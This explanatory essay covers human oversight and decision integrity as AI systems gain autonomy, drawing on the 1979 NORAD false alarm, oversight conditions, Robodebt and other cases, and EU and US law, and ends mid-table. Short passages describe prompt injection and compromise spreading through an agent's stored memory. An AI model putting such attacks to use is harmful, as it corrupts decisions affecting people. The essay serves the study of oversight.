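# Human oversight and the integrity of AI decisions as autonomy increases

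## What human oversight and integrity mean

Human oversight of an automated system means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping its decisions. Integrity, a term from computer security, means roughly that data are correct and that the processes working on them do what they should. A person who checks decisions catches some errors before they do harm. Without those checks, the data, the decision process and the resulting action must be more reliable to compensate. Public agencies, banks and hospitals face this trade-off as they hand more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI).

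The more human checking contributed, the more reliability has to make up for. A false alarm in 1979 offers an unusually clear example of what checking can contribute, because officials recorded minute by minute how a group of officers came to reject a computer's warning of nuclear attack. The computer was not an AI system, but the officers faced the same problem as anyone reviewing an automated decision.

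### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, ran a missile warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November 1979 its displays showed a mass Soviet missile attack, but no missiles were in the air. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning computers, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. Software for testing the computers had somehow passed its simulated attack to the regular display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which calls the familiar story of a technician loading the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

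The system sent the warning automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described what happened next in a memorandum to President Carter (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and they began the procedures for a real attack. Within sixty seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command (which ran the nuclear bombers) and at the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies, because some sensors reported to them directly as well as through NORAD. The warning satellites and radars were working and had detected no missiles, although the NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

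An emergency conference dismissed the threat in less than six minutes by Brown's account, or in eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces responded. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown was writing within weeks of the event and from inside the department, but he also had every reason to reassure Carter.

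The officers had a good second source. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and the radars track a solid object, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor will not usually cause one in the other. The two senators were investigating a later pair of false alerts, in June 1980, caused by a faulty chip that put the digit 2 at random into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

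In those later alerts, people also judged whether the warnings were plausible. Officers dismissed the June warnings partly because the sensors had detected nothing, but also because the numbers followed no pattern that a real launch would produce and differed between command posts. Wright thinks that in 1979, low tension between Washington and Moscow also made people sceptical from the start.

The procedure also gave them time. A possible threat went first to a conference of duty officers, then to one with senior commanders, and only then to one that included the president. Hart and Goldwater count 147 first-stage conferences on possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980. Four cases reached the second stage, and none had ever reached the third. Only people could order a response to an alarm from the computers. There was less delay at lower levels, where Strategic Air Command's duty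 officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. In June 1980 he did so, and the crews started their engines. After the June alerts, the military adopted an interim rule that required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's.

Brown found the episode reassuring and praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". The National Security Archive reports a criticism by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the same false alarm could have escalated much further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that day or if relations had been worse. Sagan's argument is stronger, because a check that depends on calm conditions will be weakest in a crisis. Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite mistake, and asked whether the same controllers would have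 recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

Much of what the officers did was simple comparison, and software could have compared NORAD's display with the satellite data faster. But someone would have had to foresee the need for that comparison, and foresight was lacking. Brown assured Carter that a new rule on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible, but a Defense Department memorandum, apparently from March 1980, deals with test data that had again gone out as real. NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

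### Oversight, autonomy and the loop

A person can watch a system without being able to change what it does. The narrower term *meaningful oversight* means oversight by people who have the information, competence, time, independence and authority to change the outcome. The officers of 1979 largely met this standard, because they had sensor data that did not pass through the faulty display and the authority to call the attack false.

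*Autonomy* is the extent to which a system's decisions take effect without a person's judgement. It differs from intelligence. A thermostat is simple but highly autonomous, while a sophisticated language model has hardly any autonomy if a lawyer rewrites every draft it produces. Autonomy has become a pressing issue with *AI agents*, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks rather than only producing answers. For example, an agent that books a flight has already spent the money by the time anyone reads its report.

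Engineers and lawyers commonly describe people's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts.

- *In the loop*: a person must approve each decision. An email program drafts a reply, and nothing leaves the outbox until the user presses send.
- *On the loop*: a person watches and can stop the system. A driver using cruise control leaves the speed to the car and keeps a foot near the brake.
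- *Out of the loop*: no person is placed to act in time. An airbag fires before the driver knows that there has been a collision.

These labels describe a person's position and indicate little about how well the person fills it. Someone who presses send without reading is still in the loop, and so is a reviewer with *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The labels also apply to individual actions, so a single system can need several. NORAD's computers sent their warning to three countries with people out of the loop, but people were in the loop for any military response.

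### Integrity and its four kinds

Computer security courses teach confidentiality, integrity and availability as three basic properties, abbreviated CIA. Confidentiality keeps information from people who have no right to it, and availability keeps systems running when people need them. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, distinguishes two senses of integrity in *The Age of Integrity* (2025). In the narrow sense, nobody has tampered with the data in storage or in transit. In the broad sense, the data are correct from collection through every later use, so an honest typing mistake breaches integrity just as a hacker's tampering does. In *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025), written with Davi Ottenheimer, he adds completeness and quality to his description of integrity.

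In the broad sense, *data integrity* means that data are accurate, complete, current, free of unauthorized changes and fit for the use made of them. This sense is the useful one for deciding how much review a decision needs, because a claimant can lose an income through a clerk's error as well as through deliberate tampering. Confidentiality and availability are no substitute for integrity, since encryption, for example, protects a wrong record just as well as a right one.

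Ottenheimer and Schneier divide integrity into four kinds in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025), an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The examples and details below are theirs.

| Kind | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Data entering the system are authentic and of good quality | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018: faulty sensor data made an automated flight-control system push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed |
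| Processing | The system turns inputs into outputs correctly | Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999: one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds, another expected newton-seconds, and the spacecraft burned up |
| Storage | Information stays correct while systems store and communicate it | US aviation, 2023: a corrupted database file forced the regulator to halt all departing flights |
| Contextual | Information flows and uses respect the norms of the setting it came from | A smart speaker picks up family conversations and turns them into advertising profiles (a hypothetical case) |

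The boundaries between these categories are loose. The Mars figures were a processing error in the software that produced them and a bad input to the software that received them. NORAD's test data are also hard to classify. They were correct for a test and became dangerous only in the live system, so the failure was one of input but also partly contextual. The chip of June 1980 damaged correct information on its way to other command posts, so it falls under storage, which in this scheme includes communication. The division is still useful as a checklist, because a reviewer who verifies that a record is genuine has yet to check whether the software read it properly or whether the agency should have used it at all.

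### Decision integrity

Ottenheimer and Schneier mention the integrity of an AI system's "decision-making processes" but do not define it separately. It needs its own definition because a decision can be bad even when the data behind it is good. *Decision integrity* means that the authorised process was applied correctly to sound data, within its limits, with a record that lets others check it. For instance, using a tool on appeals when it was approved only for sorting routine applications would exceed those limits.

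Integrity is different from accuracy. A laboratory can follow its procedure exactly, on a clean sample, and still return a false positive, as any such test sometimes does. The result is wrong but has integrity, whereas a clerk's guess lacks integrity even if it turns out to be right. The distinction matters in practice because outsiders can often check the process on the day of the decision, but may not learn whether the decision was correct for months, if ever. Still, a process with a high error rate is a poor reason to let a system act alone, even if the system follows it faithfully.

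Integrity also differs from security against attackers, because it can fail when there is no attacker. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had none, and a defence built only to keep intruders out would have missed both. Attackers do threaten integrity, for example through *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or a web page and an AI system that reads the text treats them as commands. Schneier regards most attacks on AI systems as integrity attacks.

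The definition also excludes the everyday moral sense of integrity, meaning honesty and good character. A system can have decision integrity and still apply an unjust rule. Ottenheimer and Schneier blur this distinction a little at the end of their essay, where they move from uncorrupted data to whether we can trust AI "to do what's right". Decision integrity is a narrower property that lets a court or an auditor see what rule the system followed and on what evidence, so that they can judge the rule themselves.

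### Why less oversight might demand more integrity

Ottenheimer and Schneier claim that integrity matters more as AI systems take on critical work with less human oversight. They argue that people can sometimes detect lapses, while autonomous systems may miss the warning signs and make the damage far worse. This claim combines at least four separate reasons, and some could hold even if others fail.

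The most direct argument is that people catch fewer errors when fewer people look. Its strength depends entirely on how many errors those people were catching. Losing a careful reviewer matters, but if a reviewer approves everything, removing them changes almost nothing except wage costs. The essay's own list of failures includes a telephone scam in which criminals clone a relative's voice. Human checking failed there because the fake voice fooled the people on the call.

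Errors may also spread faster, because a system that acts immediately passes on its mistake before anyone can object, as when NORAD's computers alerted three countries simultaneously. Ottenheimer and Schneier write that autonomous systems may "exponentially" increase the severity of a breach, but they give no figures. Speed can also help, because a correction to a central system may reach every later decision just as quickly.

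A single corrupted source can affect many decisions. A program with a bad table makes the same mistake in every case it handles, whereas fifty clerks would make different ones. For AI agents, the source may be planted text. An essay collected under Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "integrity"* describes how such a compromise can persist in an agent's conversation history and stored responses, then spread to later interactions and other agents. Human review protects against this only if the reviewers can see something other than the corrupted source. If Strategic Air Command had received only NORAD's display, all its officers would have relied on the same faulty information.

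The last reason is that warning signs can go unnoticed. Ottenheimer and Schneier point out in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* that flawed outputs can look valid. An experienced person may sense that something is off without having a rule for it, as the officers did in June 1980 when the missile counts made no sense. It is less clear that people reviewing ordinary paperwork do this when they are working quickly and late in the day.

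Ottenheimer and Schneier argue for this claim but do not test it. They report no experiment and compare no system with and without human review. They list ten failures but no successes, and several of the failures happened while many people were watching. By their account, Russian hackers' tampering with software from the company SolarWinds went undetected for 14 months. Both men also had a professional interest in the subject. According to Inrupt's *Data Integrity* (2025), they held senior posts at that company, whose blog has promoted Solid, a data protocol that the essay praises. None of this makes the claim wrong, and the first reason for it is close to arithmetic, but the size of the effect is unknown and will differ from one office to the next.

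### A benefits agency

An imaginary benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year, or 400 each working day. AI software reads every claim and proposes a decision, and a caseworker reviews each proposal for three minutes before it takes effect. These reviews take a total of 20 hours each working day.

All four kinds of integrity can fail here without anyone meaning harm. An applicant's file may contain another person's payslip (input), or the software may read a monthly wage as a weekly one (processing). A database fault may restore last year's address (storage). Medical details that a claimant supplied for a disability payment may be used to calculate a fraud score (contextual).

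Some of these failures end in a *harmful error*, a wrong decision that harms someone if it takes effect, such as refusing rent money to a family that qualifies for it. The *error rate*, written *p*, is the share of decisions that are harmful errors before any human review. At the agency it is 1%, or 1,000 harmful errors a year and four among the 400 proposals on an average working day. The *catch rate*, written *d*, is the share of harmful errors that review finds and corrects before they take effect.

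The agency will tolerate at most 100 uncaught harmful errors a year. This limit is the starting point for its *integrity requirement*, which sets how reliable data, process and action must be, and how strong the evidence for that reliability must be, before a system may act. With the current software, caseworkers have to catch at least nine in ten harmful errors to stay within the limit. Without caseworkers, the software would have to make at most a tenth as many harmful errors as it does now. The agency knows how many minutes caseworkers spend on each claim but has never measured how many of the errors they find.

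## Deciding what counts as meaningful oversight

An assessor can begin by checking whether the benefits agency's caseworkers are in a position to find an error and correct it. This is simpler than counting the errors they find, which would be slow because someone would have to establish which decisions were wrong. A caseworker who cannot see the payslip behind a proposal, or who cannot reject the proposal, will catch almost no errors, however conscientious they are.

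### Six conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms and take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person can reliably avert a risk only if they have causal power (some action available to them would avert it), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action), self-control (they are able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out).

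The *causal power* an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot needs a stop button, whereas someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may need only the right to disregard its ranking. Overseers have no causal power if the stop button is broken or their office ignores their objections. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to act well, which may be much less than knowing everything about it. *Self-control* means being able to choose an action and follow it through, including staying attentive. Supervising a fleet of self-driving cars, for example, may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. An overseer with *fitting intentions* wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the interests of everyone involved.

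Sterz and colleagues deliberately omit competence as a separate condition. They take it to mean knowing what to do and being able to do it, so in their view their four conditions already include it. That is reasonable as philosophy, but an assessor cannot inspect epistemic access the way they can inspect a training record. Time and independence raise the same difficulty, because Sterz and colleagues discuss both only as influences on the four conditions. For an inspection, it helps to split the four conditions into six that an assessor can check from evidence.

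| Condition | Derived from | Question for the assessor | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Epistemic access | Can the reviewer see evidence that the system did not produce? | The reviewer's screen, with a real case on it |
| Competence | Epistemic access, self-control | Could the reviewer decide the case without the system's proposal? | Training records, including practice on past errors |
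| Time | Epistemic access, causal power | Can the reviewer study the evidence before the decision takes effect? | Time stamps, compared with how long an unhurried decision takes |
| Independence | Self-control, epistemic access | Can the reviewer form a separate view and disagree without penalty? | Rules on overrides, and private interviews with reviewers |
| Authority | Causal power | Does the reviewer's refusal change the outcome? | The history of a decision that a reviewer rejected |
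| Suitable motives | Fitting intentions | What does the organisation reward? | Targets, bonuses and appraisal forms |

Strength in one condition cannot make up for a gap in another, since even an excellent reviewer cannot change a decision without the authority to do so. Each condition is also a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, because the answer varies by setting. An assessor can use their account to decide what to examine, but still has to set the passing threshold according to how much harm an error would do.

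The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines meaningful oversight by its results instead. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes it as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A reviewer can satisfy every row of the table and still fall short of this definition by missing most errors. Sterz and colleagues claim that their conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, but this is largely true by definition, since having "sufficient" knowledge already means knowing enough to avert the risk. In practice, the six conditions work best for screening out weak reviews, which fail at least one condition, before measuring the results of those that pass.

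### How review fails when a condition is missing

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override its choice but little support for doing so. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the way the system presented its results made it hard to judge whether a classification suited the individual. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An assessor who asked only whether advisers had the right to change the outcome would have judged this oversight meaningful.

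In the United Kingdom in 2020, some of the people competent to oversee a grading algorithm had no authority over it. The exams regulator Ofqual used the algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

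Authority does not guarantee understanding either. Judges in the Basque Country have used a score, originally developed for the police, that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS cites reports that judges and police officers often had too little training to interpret the score, and that some followed it without evaluating it. Judges have more formal independence than most officials, so the case suggests that independence helps little when the person using a score does not understand it.

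The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS points out that a reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs judgement to decide whether it shows a traffic offence. Subcontractors that check flagged posts for social media companies often expect moderators to assess a post's harm within seconds, whatever it contains.

Reviewers need to be independent of the system as well as of their managers. A judge who sees a high score for the risk of reoffending alongside the case file will tend to notice the facts that fit the score. Sterz and colleagues call this anchoring, and one remedy they discuss is to hide the output until the reviewer has reached a view. This takes longer, which is a problem for an organisation that bought the system to save time.

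An organisation can also give capable reviewers the wrong motives. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Many employees processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A milder pressure exists when rejecting a proposal requires a written report and accepting it requires nothing, since a reviewer who is unsure then has a reason to accept. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work would make reviewers more likely to have suitable motives, though good job design will have difficulty offsetting a quota.

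### Tracking and tracing

Better motives alone would not have fixed Robodebt. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, so someone who worked for six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six could appear to owe money. A caseworker who applied this rule carefully would have confirmed a debt that did not exist. The six conditions concern the reviewer, so an assessor also needs a way to judge the arrangement around the reviewer.

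In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written with the debate over autonomous weapons in mind, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that a person can be in the loop and have no real control, like a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on. They add that people might keep control of a system that nobody is supervising at that moment. They set two conditions for meaningful human control.

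*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of the situation, so that it would change if those reasons or facts changed. Robodebt failed this condition. The scheme's legitimate reason was to recover money that people owed, but its calculation ignored when they had earned their income, which helped determine whether they owed anything.

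*Tracing* means that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and its possible effects, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. At the benefits agency, this might be the official who approved the software for deciding claims, provided they knew about its 1% error rate. If nobody at the agency or the supplier understood that the software might harm 1,000 claimants a year, tracing would fail even if the caseworkers were attentive.

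This account becomes more useful as review becomes rarer, because it does not assume that someone checks each case. It is also harder to apply, because an official's relevant reasons may conflict, such as paying families quickly and protecting public money, and somebody must decide which the software should follow. Tracing also has a weakness, because a responsible executive may understand the system perfectly and still be unable to stop today's wrong decision. An agency that relies on caseworkers therefore needs to meet the six conditions too.

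### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

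Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word is difficult to interpret. In guidance first adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities said that some human involvement is not always enough to avoid Article 22. Otherwise, a company could pay someone to click "approve". The authorities said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

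The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result in April 2023, in a case against Uber. The company had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said that its staff had investigated, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court treated the decisions as automated because Uber had not shown that its reviewers' involvement was much more than a symbolic act. This need for proof is why every row of the table above includes a requirement for evidence.

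In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the idea in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender decides whether to make the loan.

The EU AI Act approaches oversight through product safety. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were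 to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which it names as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it puts the duty in the right place, because it addresses the provider. Tiredness, workload and training all affect automation bias, and the deployer controls much of this. They think Article 26 could plausibly be read as giving deployers a matching duty, but the text does not state one.

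Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning. They think the law should require measures that work, because oversight under Article 14 must be effective. But proving that a measure failed would be difficult. One bad decision rarely establishes bias, since careful reviewers also make mistakes, and re-creating the review as an experiment would cost too much in most cases. They conclude that courts will probably have to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, for instance by checking time stamps and the information overseers received.

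Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, and the tool fails by one person. The employer might still judge the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use neither standard. An overseer who accepts the tool's list may be biased or may have a different view of fairness.

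### Colorado, California and the United Kingdom

Colorado's SB 26-189 puts more of the burden on the organisation that makes the decision. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions in fields such as employment, lending and housing. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that the law applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision, even if a person reviews every output.

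The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter on recruitment. The rules presume that a score, rank or recommendation software produces about a person materially influenced a decision if the organisation looked at it before or during that decision. The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, the presumption still applies to a hiring manager who studies work samples and interviews every candidate but also sees the AI scores. That manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the top name on the list cannot.

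A decision in which the organisation went against the software's output also counts as evidence, but only as a sign that disagreement is possible. If harmful errors were the only ones worth correcting at the benefits agency, a perfect caseworker would change only four of 400 proposals. So a low rate of disagreement may mean either careless review or good software.

Colorado lets people ask for human review after an adverse decision, although an organisation has to offer it only where commercially reasonable. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the reviewer needs training and the power to overturn the decision, and may not simply accept the software's output. Staney reports that under the adopted rules, the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without AI assistance in the review.

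Enforcement of Colorado's ADMT Act is uncertain. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the rules still needed an opinion from the attorney general and official publication in late November, and they become final twenty days after that. The AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the judge to block it. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the judge rules on that motion. The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), that such a statement does not bind future decisions and that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs.

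California's privacy regulations, which will also apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027, give human review a different legal effect. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the test for human involvement: a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If a business's reviewers meet this test, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to that decision. The regulations are separate from SB 947, a California bill on automated decisions by employers.

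The United Kingdom amended its version of the GDPR in 2025 so that a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

| Law | Who must review | When | What the organisation must show |
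|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with authority and competence to change the decision | Before the decision, to keep it from being solely automated; afterwards, if the person asks | Human involvement was more than symbolic |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People with competence, training, authority and support | While the system is in use | The design allows effective oversight, and the deployer chose suitable people |
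| Colorado, presumption of influence | The person making the decision | Before or during the decision | Independent analysis of other substantial information, with time, authority and expertise |
| Colorado, review on request | A trained person with power to override, without AI assistance | After an adverse decision, within 45 days | The reviewer did not defer to the output |
| California privacy regulations | A person who can interpret the output and change the decision | Before the decision, or on appeal | The reviewer analysed the output and other relevant information |
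| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | A person with meaningful involvement | Before the decision; afterwards, if the person asks | Involvement was meaningful, given how far the decision depends on profiling |

Most rows in the table include authority and some form of competence, but hardly any include suitable motives, and none of these laws sets a minimum review time. A Robodebt employee with a quota could meet much of the table's wording, so an assessor who checks only legal compliance may miss suitable motives, the condition that failed in that case.

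### Objections to oversight rules

Ben Green, a legal scholar and computer scientist, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight those policies expect. He also argued that the promise of a human check reassures the public and lets an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say on the plan.

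Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but they cite cases where operators detected a system's errors and research on what helps them do so. The EDPS agrees with much of the criticism and concludes that oversight should be one safeguard among several, and never an excuse for deploying a defective system. Neither reply removes the incentive that Green describes, which is strongest where human review exempts a decision from the rules. California's test allows this, and so does Article 22 if a court is easily satisfied that the review was meaningful. The AI Act is less exposed to this problem because its oversight duty adds to separate duties on accuracy and risk management.

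Colorado's record is mixed. Its presumption makes organisations prove that a review was real, which is close to what Green wants. But when the legislature replaced its earlier AI statute, it dropped the annual impact assessment, as Jones Walker notes. An impact assessment examines the system before anyone relies on it, and reviewing individual cases cannot replace that. Green is right that an agency should ask whether the software is fit for use before it asks who will check the results.

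The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that oversight can shift blame to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This "protects the integrity of the technological system" (quoted in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025, the print edition of the EDPS paper).

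In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators criticised the driver's inattention and found that Uber had done too little to ensure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

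The account by Sterz and colleagues partly answers Elish. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An employer who withholds the time or information a reviewer needs therefore weakens any case for blaming the reviewer. Several people can share responsibility, so the employer may bear the larger part. The EDPS adds that investigators should ask why the procedures made the failure possible before asking why one person did not prevent it.

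These replies concern who should be blamed, so they do not answer Elish's point about who is blamed in practice. Removing all personal accountability would not solve the problem either, because people who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. A fair arrangement would hold reviewers accountable only for what they could see and change, and would record those limits in advance. The six conditions can serve as that record.

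### Review owed to the person

Review has purposes besides catching errors, the only one considered so far. Suppose the agency's software correctly refuses a claim for rent money. A review for accuracy would find nothing to fix, but the claimant may still want to know the reason, put her case to someone, and know who is answerable for the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR reflects this by letting people express their point of view and contest a decision without first showing a mistake.

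People disagree about whether this matters independently of accuracy. A sceptic could say that a correct answer today respects the claimant more than a hearing in six weeks with a hurried official, and that software can explain its own reasons. The best reply is that explaining a decision differs from taking responsibility for it. An official can accept that a rule produces a cruel result in this case, make an exception where the law allows one, or report the rule to someone who can change it. Laux and Ruschemeier add that in court, no standard of correctness exists outside the legal process. A fair hearing is therefore part of what makes a court's decision right. Which decisions should stay with people for this reason is a separate question, which comes up again in deciding where to place human review.

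The two purposes call for different arrangements. Review for accuracy has to happen before the decision takes effect, should concentrate on the most likely and most serious errors, and can shrink if the software improves. Review that an organisation owes to the person affected has to be available to anyone who asks, and remains necessary even if the software improves. The reviewer still needs the authority to change the decision, because otherwise the review does not meet that obligation.

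Organisations sometimes offer an appeal as a substitute for checking. This is risky because appeals come after a decision has taken effect, so they add nothing to the catch rate. Even if the agency counted every error corrected on appeal as harmless, 900 of the 1,000 people affected each year would have to appeal and win to keep the total within its limit of 100.

### The three-minute review

Suppose an assessor now visits the benefits agency. The caseworkers used to decide claims by hand, so they have the competence, for now. They also have the authority, because they can change any proposal and the change takes effect. Their screen shows the proposed decision and a summary of the claimant's documents written by the software. If the software misreads a monthly wage as a weekly one, the summary will contain the same mistake. The original payslip is in another system that few caseworkers open,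 so the review fails for lack of information.

Three minutes might be enough to check a claim from someone with one employer and one payslip. But if opening the documents and working out the entitlement takes 12 minutes on average, checking all 400 claims would take 80 staff hours each working day, and the agency has 20. The caseworkers' independence and motives are also doubtful, because they must write a justification whenever they reject a proposal, and their supervisor's weekly chart counts only completed claims.

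The agency could easily fix some of this by putting an image of the payslip beside the figure the software took from it, removing the chart, and asking caseworkers for a short reason whichever way they decide. The shortage of time is harder to fix. In 20 hours the caseworkers could review 100 claims properly. If the agency chose those claims at random, even perfect reviewers would find on average one of the day's four harmful errors, and about 750 a year would get through.

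The legal position depends on where the agency is. In the EU, the AI Act would treat its software as high-risk from December 2027. If a claimant relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, a record showing that every review lasted three minutes would be weak evidence that the reviews were more than symbolic. Colorado's law covers public benefits, but the state's Department of Law says it does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). A public agency there would be encouraged, but not required, to comply.

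The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a system is deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. For the agency, this would mean planning as if the catch rate were zero until it has evidence that the rate is higher.

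## How human review weakens as automation improves

A review can meet all six conditions when an organisation installs a system and fail two years later, even if the procedure stays the same. By then the reviewers expect the proposals to be correct and no longer do the underlying work themselves.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a plant partly because they regard its operators as unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators keep the remaining tasks, mostly watching the automatic controls and taking over when the controls fail.

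Both jobs suit people badly. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, but an operator who rarely controls the plant gets little practice. It also requires knowing the plant's current state, which operators learn by controlling it. Automation therefore leaves operators least prepared for serious faults, which demand the most from them. Bainbridge also found it odd that a company installs automatic controls because they outperform the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether they are performing well.

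The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they had skills their successors would never acquire. The benefits agency is still at this early stage, because its caseworkers used to decide claims themselves. Bainbridge drew on psychology and experience of control rooms, and reported no experiment of her own. The evidence on whether her argument holds for a radiologist or a caseworker comes from later research, which has tested parts of it separately.

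### Five mechanisms and their signs

Reviewers may rarely disagree with the software only because it is good, so an assessor needs more specific signs of weak review. Each of the five mechanisms below has such a sign.

| Mechanism | Cause | Sign |
|---|---|---|
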